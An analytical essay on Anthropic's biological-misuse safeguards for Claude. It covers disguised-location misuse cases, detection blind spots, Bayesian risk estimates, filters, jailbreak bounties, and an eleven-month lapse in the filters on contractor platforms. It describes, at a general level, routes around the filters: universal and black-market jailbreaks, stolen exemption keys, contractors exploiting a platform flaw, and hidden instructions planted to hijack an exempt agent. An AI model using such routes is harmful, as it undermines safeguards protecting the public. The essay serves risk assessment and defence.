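The five biological cases are harder to interpret. All of the users were working scientists in places where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude, and all had disguised their location.

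| Research | What Claude contributed | What the biology filter did |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the chikungunya virus that could make it more harmful | Editing of later research documents | Blocked the original grant application |
| How bird flu adapts to mammals | Study planning, data analysis and editing | Kept the work on two of Anthropic's weakest models |
| Immune evasion in the family of viruses that includes smallpox | A complete grant application, drafted by Claude Opus 5 in about an hour | Let it through |
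| An atlas of venom toxins, meant for painkillers and other drugs | Building the atlas and software to design new molecules | Largely let it through |
| Redesign of toxins for a national research programme | Design work and progress reports | Largely let it through |

Anthropic banned the accounts and shared its findings on the chikungunya case with governments and other AI companies. It withheld the names of the scientists, their institutions and their countries because it doesn't claim that they meant harm, and naming them could endanger them. In three of the five cases, Claude had given substantial help before Anthropic acted. In the chikungunya case, the people who ran the platform that gave scientists covert access to Claude were back within days of the ban. Some news coverage still gave the impression that Anthropic had stopped the research. WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse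 of its AI*, for instance, reports that the company blocked each malicious activity it identified.

Outside experts disagreed about what the cases meant. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the report before publication, called them "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models, according to the *New York Times* article quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Says It Blocked Possible Efforts to Build Biological Weapons* (2026). Anthropic made a much weaker claim. The biodefence scholar Gregory Koblentz said it was impossible to tell whether the research had any connection to a weapons programme. He would want to know about the researchers' publications, funding and institutions. The virologist Marc Eloit said that in every example he had seen, scientists could have done the work without AI, although he thought AI put it within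 reach of more people.

In *Anthropic Park 2*, a column that collects these reactions, Wain-Hobson objects that the experts ignored how hard the users had tried to hide. He doesn't expect conscientious researchers to hide. But scientists in these places have to hide their location to use Claude, whatever they are working on. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Disguising a location is therefore weak evidence of a hostile purpose. It is more suspicious that the scientist in the fifth case told Claude to keep the identities of the toxins vague in official progress reports.

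Even complete access to users' conversations might not reveal what their work is for, because the users may not know themselves. Anthropic points out that the Soviet weapons programme Biopreparat employed thousands of scientists, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research.

The cases are more informative about who is interested. Anthropic had designed the filters on these models mainly to keep novices from making known weapons. The people it found were trained scientists with laboratories and, in several cases, state support. They resemble the attackers in Anthropic's threat model for novel weapons, which is less detailed. This resemblance is a reason to work on that threat model, even if all five projects were innocent.

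Real misuse cases provide less evidence about uplift than about intent. A blocked request shows what someone wanted, but the model didn't help with it. In the bird flu case, Anthropic judged that the help was limited and mostly clerical. Opus 5 saved someone a great deal of writing on a grant application, but that work is rarely the main obstacle to a weapons programme.

Some users also moved to other models when Claude refused. The platform in the chikungunya case sent requests that Claude refused to a competitor's model. Zhipu, a Chinese developer that was trying to copy the hacking skills of American models, switched from Claude Fable to Claude Opus 4.6 and another company's leading model because it thought their safeguards were weaker. These cases are evidence that one developer's safeguards partly divert misuse elsewhere. A threat may therefore disappear from a developer's own records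 while the misuse continues.

### What detection misses

Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable and new, and says they aren't typical of misuse, so readers can't use them to work out how common any kind of misuse is.

A complete list of detected cases would be misleading too, because unskilled attackers are easier to catch. Suppose that 50 unskilled groups and 40 skilled ones misuse a model in a year, and that the developer detects 60 per cent of the unskilled groups but only 5 per cent of the skilled ones. It finds 30 unskilled groups and two skilled ones, so unskilled groups make up 94 per cent of its cases but only 56 per cent of the attackers. If the developer then improves its detection of skilled groups to 25 per cent, it will find ten the next year. That would look like a fivefold rise in skilled misuse even if the number of skilled groups had stayed the same.

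The most capable attackers may not appear in Anthropic's logs, since they can run an open-weight model on their own computers. In biology, they may not need a chatbot either. The bioengineering researcher in War on the Rocks argues that specialised AI tools, such as programs that predict how proteins fold, matter most for designing viruses, and that developers can build them with a fraction of the resources a frontier model needs. The logs would not include that work unless the user also asked Claude about it.

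### What a quiet year shows

Bayes' rule shows how far a year without an AI-assisted mass-casualty attack should lower an estimate of the risk. Suppose an analyst thinks it equally likely that the yearly chance of such an attack is 1 per cent or 10 per cent, which makes the overall estimate 5.5 per cent. A year passes without an attack. The probability that the higher figure is right becomes

(0.5 × 0.90) / (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.99) ≈ 0.476.

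Suppose the annual probability of an attack is equally likely to be 1 or 10 per cent, which gives an overall estimate of 5.5 per cent. One year without an attack lowers that estimate only to 5.3 per cent, and ten such years lower it to 3.5 per cent. A single attack in the first year would raise the probability that the 10 per cent figure is correct from 50 to 91 per cent.

The rarer an event is, the less an analyst can learn from a year without one. In the next table, the analyst again starts by assuming that the low and high rates are equally likely. The second row uses Righetti's estimates of the yearly chance of a deliberate epidemic with and without AI help.

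| Low and high rates | Chance of a quiet year at each rate | Probability of the high rate after a quiet year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or 10% a year | 99% or 90% | 48% |
| 0.15% or 1.05% a year | 99.85% or 98.95% | 49.8% |
| An average of one or ten attacks a year | 37% or 0.005% | 0.01% |

The last row is closer to cybercrime, where attacks are so frequent that a year with few of them would settle the question. Analysts can learn from each year's cases how many attackers there are, how often they succeed and how much damage they do, then correct each factor in a threat model separately. In biology, analysts have five ambiguous cases and no attacks to learn from.

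Analysts could learn faster by counting attempts as well as attacks. Suppose there are 20 serious attempts to use a model for every attack that succeeds. The two rates in the first row then imply averages of 0.2 and 2 attempts a year. If the developer noticed every attempt, a year without one would cut the probability of the higher rate from 50 to 14 per cent. If it noticed only one attempt in ten, a year with none recorded would cut the probability only to about 46 per cent, hardly better than counting attacks alone. An absence of recorded attempts is therefore reassuring only to the extent that the developer detects attempts reliably, and it can't measure that from the cases it has caught. It could learn more by having testers imitate attackers on its live service and counting how many its investigators notice.

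Counting attempts also assumes that a more dangerous model leads more people to try. If the model mainly makes the same few people more likely to succeed, the number of attempts will stay flat while the risk rises. Safeguards make the count harder to interpret. If there are few attempts in a year when filters are on, the filters may be working, the model may never have been dangerous, or the attackers may have gone elsewhere.

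## Fitting safeguards to the threat model

To design safeguards, a developer has to guess how an attacker would use the model. Stopping a novice who needs help for months requires different protections than stopping a trained scientist who needs one good answer. For known biological weapons, Anthropic mainly expects the novice.

### Protection against a long project

That expectation determines which jailbreaks matter most. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic prioritizes jailbreaks that are universal and leave the model about as competent as before. A universal jailbreak works on question after question in the dangerous field. A jailbreak that works only occasionally, or that makes the answers vague or wrong, would leave a novice without usable help at some point in the project.

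Suppose a project needs correct answers to 40 dangerous questions, and a trick has an independent 90 per cent chance of getting each one. The attacker would have only about a 1.5 per cent chance of getting all 40 (0.9⁴⁰). The real chance would be higher, because an attacker can rephrase a question or look for the answer elsewhere, but each new attempt also gives the developer another chance to notice.

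Anthropic's main safeguard is a set of filters that check users' requests and the model's replies in real time. To find weaknesses in them, it pays outside hackers up to $45,000 for each new universal jailbreak. The hackers try to get useful answers to eight harmful biology questions, and Anthropic pays more for jailbreaks that work broadly. An average of more than 100 people a month have taken part since May 2025. The bounty uncovers only the jailbreaks that people choose to report, and Anthropic acknowledges that it would work less well if universal jailbreaks sold for more elsewhere. The company therefore also pays specialist firms to search criminal markets for them.

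The threat model also affects how quickly Anthropic has to repair a weakness. In 2025 it expected that an effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would exist on no more than one day in every five to ten. Short lapses are less serious under this threat model because a novice who lost the model's help after a few days would hardly have started. But the share of days doesn't show how long each lapse lasts. Twelve lapses of three days each and a single lapse of 36 days both come to about one day in ten over a year, but only the second would give an attacker five unbroken weeks. A limit on the longest lapse would fit the threat model better.

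A long project also gives investigators more time to notice an attacker. If they had a 5 per cent chance of noticing one each day, they would notice someone who used the model for 60 days about 95 per cent of the time. But they can only look for patterns in records that the company has kept. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) says that Anthropic is moving towards keeping 30 days of data from its most capable models, although some customers want it to keep none. Anthropic has seen attackers use stolen accounts or access keys against the customers who owned them, and it caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests. Thirty days of records would still cover only a third of a three-month weapons project at any one time.

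### If one good session is enough

Anthropic concedes that one conversation might be enough, and Mowshowitz thinks it could plausibly give substantial uplift, because only one or two obstacles may be holding an attacker back. In August, Anthropic argued that its models' poor strategic judgement made this unlikely. Mowshowitz replies that the attacker may need a specific piece of knowledge more than a strategy. His argument is strongest for people who already have training, because an experienced laboratory worker might have only one gap to fill, while a novice has many.

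There is little direct evidence on whether long use of a model builds expertise. In the laboratory trial of mid-2025 models, novices who used the models more did no better, which is a reason to doubt that it does. But those models may have been too weak for the effect to appear.

How good the safeguards need to be depends heavily on how many answers a misuser needs and how many times they can try. A trick for getting past them that works one time in ten is nearly useless to someone who needs 40 answers, but someone who needs one answer and can try 20 times has about an 88 per cent chance of getting it (1 − 0.9²⁰).

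| Safeguard | If the attacker needs months of help | If one session is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Filters | Can miss some requests and still disrupt the project | Must catch nearly every dangerous request |
| Bounty | Should pay most for universal jailbreaks | Should also pay well for a trick that gets one important answer |
| Repairs | Can take a few days | Help only if someone reports the weakness before an attacker uses it |
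| Review of past conversations | Can stop a project that is under way | Can identify the attacker only after the model has helped |

Anthropic would still have some protection in the second case, partly because many jailbreaks in its limited tests made the model's answers worse, often much worse.

### The February safety case

A developer can combine its evidence about safeguards in a safety case, a structured argument that the residual risk is acceptable. The argument starts with one main claim, divides it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each, so that critics can point to the step they reject.

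Anthropic's February report contains an example of a safety case, although the company doesn't call it one. Its main claim is that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using Anthropic's products or stealing its models' weights. For its weaker models, Anthropic argues that even full access would give an attacker little help. For the stronger ones, it lists eight ways an attacker might get lasting help and argues that the safeguards make each unlikely to succeed.

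| Route | Anthropic's argument |
|---|---|
| Use a publicly known universal jailbreak | Anthropic had learned of none since it upgraded its filters in May 2025 |
| Discover a universal jailbreak alone | Extensive testing had found few, and most seemed to make the model much less capable |
| Get a secret jailbreak from someone else, for instance on the black market | The seller would have to keep it from anyone who might report it, and the purchase could expose the buyer |
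| Get an exemption from the filters, or steal the key of someone who has one | Anthropic vets these users, monitors what they do and looks for leaked keys |
| Steal the model's weights | Security is strong enough to make this very hard for most attackers |
| Use a copy that someone else has stolen and shared | The thief would also have to spread it without Anthropic finding out and shutting it down |
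| [Redacted] | [Redacted] |
| Ask harmless-looking questions that add up to dangerous help | Anthropic designed the filters to limit this |

Anthropic considered the first route the most likely, and the evidence on it was mixed. It had fixed every jailbreak reported through the bounty or by outside testers except the most recent one. But the fixes had taken longer than it hoped, and an attacker who found the same weakness could have used it in the meantime. Its searches of private forums had found nothing, but it couldn't tell whether this was because there was nothing to find or because the searchers hadn't reached the right places.

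The small number of jailbreaks found is weaker evidence of robust safeguards than it looks. Mowshowitz notes from the August report that the UK AI Security Institute seems much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources. If one skilled team can find weaknesses that 100 bounty hunters miss, another team might find more.

Exemptions involve a different trade-off, because scientists need them to do legitimate work. In November 2025 Anthropic stopped exempting whole organisations and began approving individual employees at large ones. It also began to consider whether an organisation's own activities could add to the risk. Its service for the American government runs without the filters and has no fixed limit on users, although they need a security clearance and access to secret networks. If each of 10,000 exempt users had a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of misusing the model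 or losing their key to someone who would, the chance of at least one such case would be about 10 per cent a year. Anthropic expects to grant more exemptions, so its vetting will have to improve to keep the risk constant.

Even if each route is unlikely to work, the chance that at least one does can also be much higher. If each of the eight had an independent 2 per cent chance of giving some attacker lasting help, the chance that at least one did would be about 15 per cent. In practice the routes aren't independent, because attackers can choose the easiest. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic expects the incentive to steal its weights to grow as it closes off other ways of getting unrestricted use of its models.

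Anthropic published no probabilities for the separate routes. It judged its models' overall contribution to the risk to be "very low but not negligible". Anthropic also judged that it met the standard it recommends for models at the CB-1 threshold.

### Eleven months without filters

Anthropic's list left out a route that was open at the time. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes the company's disclosure, in its August risk report, that the biological filters did not run on any traffic from its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. Contractors use these platforms to converse with Anthropic's models and judge their answers. Roughly 50,000 people had access, most of whom could hold open-ended conversations with a model, and they produced about 133 million exchanges.

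Outside vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted these people. Many of the vendors couldn't have screened out even the relatively unskilled attackers in the CB-1 threat model. Anthropic thinks such an attacker could probably have found work at one of these vendors before April 2026.

The cause was a setting meant only for internal use, which switched off both the filters and the record of what they would have flagged. If filters miss 10 per cent of dangerous requests and reviewers independently miss 20 per cent of those, only 2 per cent escape both. But if one setting disables the filters and leaves the reviewers with nothing to read, every dangerous request gets through.

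In February, Anthropic wrote that it would treat a failure of its filters as somewhat worse than the existence of a universal jailbreak if the failure led the model to answer harmful requests. It expected such failures to be rare, but one had already been under way for months.

None of the company's checks revealed it. The February report describes regular tests that send identical prompts through Amazon's cloud, Google's cloud and Anthropic's own service to confirm that the filters block the same things on each. Those tests cover the services where Anthropic expected attacks, but Anthropic later acknowledged that the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". Bounty hunters did not find it either, because they were attacking filters that worked.

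Anthropic might have caught the problem by starting from its traffic instead of its list of attackers. It could have sent a harmless test prompt, designed to trigger the filters, through every channel that gave access to a model. It could also have looked for busy channels with suspiciously few alarms. The affected channel had none in eleven months, but a working filter would almost certainly have flagged something, since the later review classed more than a thousand transcripts as high risk.

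### What the review could find

After discovering the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything people had sent during the period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from contractors sending dangerous requests as a test, and 62 from elsewhere. Staff read all 62 and a random sample of 30 from the 378. They found a handful of conversations on subjects with both peaceful and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse.

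This is fairly good evidence against an obvious, sustained attempt to get help with a weapon, but weaker evidence about someone who took a testing job for that purpose. Anthropic says such a job would have given an attacker the necessary access, and the staff read only 8 per cent of the 378 flagged test transcripts. A sample that size would have had about an 82 per cent chance of including at least one of an attacker's transcripts if the attacker had produced 20 of them, but only an 8 per cent chance if they had produced one. Even if the sample had included one, the reader might not have recognised it, because testers are supposed to ask dangerous questions.

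Anthropic concludes that the gap is very unlikely to have raised the real risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. Short conversations are reassuring only if an attacker needs sustained help, so the conclusion depends on the same assumption as the safeguards.

The rarity of attackers gives some independent reassurance. Righetti's best guess was that 0.3 in every million biologists with doctorates would attempt an attack in a given year, a higher rate than he assumed for other people. If the 50,000 contractors were equally inclined, the chance that they included even one such person would be about 1.5 per cent a year. His range for the rate puts that chance between about 0.15 and 14 per cent. These figures apply only if the contractors are a random group, but someone who knew about the gap could have applied for a job to use it.

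Anthropic nevertheless revised its February verdict and now rates the risk its models posed at that time as low instead of very low. It also said the discovery made it more likely that there are similar problems it doesn't know about. That seems a better reason for the change than anything in the transcripts. A safety case that depends on a complete list of routes becomes less credible when the list turns out to be incomplete, even if nobody used the missing route.

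Mowshowitz similarly says that if someone told him they had got past Anthropic's filters, he would think there was a good chance they had gone around them without needing a jailbreak. In a separate incident, a few contractors exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to get a key to models outside their assigned work. The key worked for several weeks before an outsider tipped off Anthropic, and for about two of those weeks it gave access to Claude Mythos Preview without biological filters. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day.

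The August report also considers an attacker who plants hidden instructions to make a filter-exempt AI agent work on a weapon. Anthropic thinks this is extremely unlikely to give meaningful help. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's most interesting argument is that anyone who could reliably hijack agents could already make money by using them for ordinary computing work, yet no large operation of this kind seems to exist. The argument works well against large-scale hijacking, which would probably attract notice, but less well against an attacker who needs to hijack one particular agent once.

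Outside reviewers might be better at spotting a route the company has missed, because they don't start from the company's list. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request such a review but had not done so for the August report. Mowshowitz wants the trust to request one next time. The Next Web says no rival has published anything comparable about failures in its safeguards, so it is hard to know whether Anthropic's failures were unusual.

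### What broad filters cost

A developer can reduce the risk of missing dangerous conversations by making its filters block more, but most of what they block will then be harmless. If one in every 100,000 biology conversations is dangerous, 10 million conversations include only 100 dangerous ones.

| Filter | Dangerous conversations blocked | Harmless conversations blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Broad: catches 95 per cent of dangerous conversations and blocks 1 per cent of harmless ones | 95 | About 100,000 |
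| Narrow: catches 80 per cent and blocks 0.1 per cent | 80 | About 10,000 |

The broad filter stops 15 more dangerous conversations than the narrow filter and interrupts about 90,000 more harmless ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends partly on the threat model. An attacker who needs dozens of answers will struggle against either filter, but one who needs a single answer has a 20 per cent chance of getting it on the first attempt with the narrow filter and a 5 per cent chance with the broad one.

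SecureBio's set of hazardous and harmless biology questions measures how often a safeguard allows hazardous requests and how often it blocks harmless ones. To estimate the harm from blocking harmless requests, a developer also needs to know how many of them people make and how much each blocked request matters. A vaccine researcher may lose weeks, while a student can usually find the answer elsewhere.

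The balance is harder to strike for novel weapons because the attackers in that threat model are experts, whose questions could look much like those of other leading scientists in their field. In February, the only measure Anthropic listed against this threat was to keep monitoring what its models could do, though it mentioned filters as a future possibility.

The August report's estimates show how uncertain the benefit of such filters would be. As Mowshowitz reports them, each threat actor has a 1 to 10 per cent chance of trying to develop such a weapon, and each attempt has a 1 to 10 per cent chance of success. If an attempt succeeds, there is a 5 to 20 per cent chance per decade that someone releases the weapon, deliberately or by accident. The report puts the overall chance of a catastrophe at between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50 per decade, which matches these figures if there are about ten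 actors.

Suppose the damage would be $85 trillion, ten times the United Nations' early forecast of output lost to Covid-19. The expected damage is then about $425 million a year at the low end and $170 billion at the high end. A filter that removed 1 per cent of the risk would be worth about $4 million a year at the low end and $1.7 billion at the high end. If it cost researchers $500 million a year in lost work, it would fail a cost-benefit test on the low estimate and pass on the high one. Mowshowitz thinks even the high estimate is too low, mainly because past laboratory programmes make him expect more accidental releases.

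Developers can avoid part of this trade-off by giving different users different versions of a model. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have the same weights, according to ai.rud.is. Anthropic put broader filters on Fable 5, which is generally available, and offers Mythos 5 by invitation. The filters on Fable 5 can be cruder because some of the people they would hinder can apply for Mythos 5. This approach relies more on vetting, which failed to cover the contractors.

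### Barriers outside the model

A developer's filters cover only its own models, and nobody can impose them on an open-weight model that runs on an attacker's computer. But information is only one step towards an attack, as Steph Guerra of RAND points out, so governments and suppliers can also block later steps. For example, companies that make DNA can check customers and their orders, whichever model a customer has used.

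Suppose that 100 people attempt an attack, 60 with an open-weight model and 40 with a filtered one. Filters that stop 90 per cent of the second group leave 64 attempts. Without filters, checks on DNA orders that stop 80 per cent of all attempts leave 20. With both in place, about 13 remain. In this example the checks stop many more attempts than the filters, because attackers can't avoid them by switching models. The checks would be less effective against someone who already had the material or could make it without ordering DNA.

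These figures assume that the two barriers work independently. A DNA supplier runs its checks on its own systems, so the setting that disabled Anthropic's filters could not have disabled the checks too. But an AI model can weaken the checks by advising customers on how to get past them, as SecureBio found with an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra. A developer should therefore give high priority to blocking requests for this advice, since a customer who learns to evade the checks can use that knowledge with any other model.
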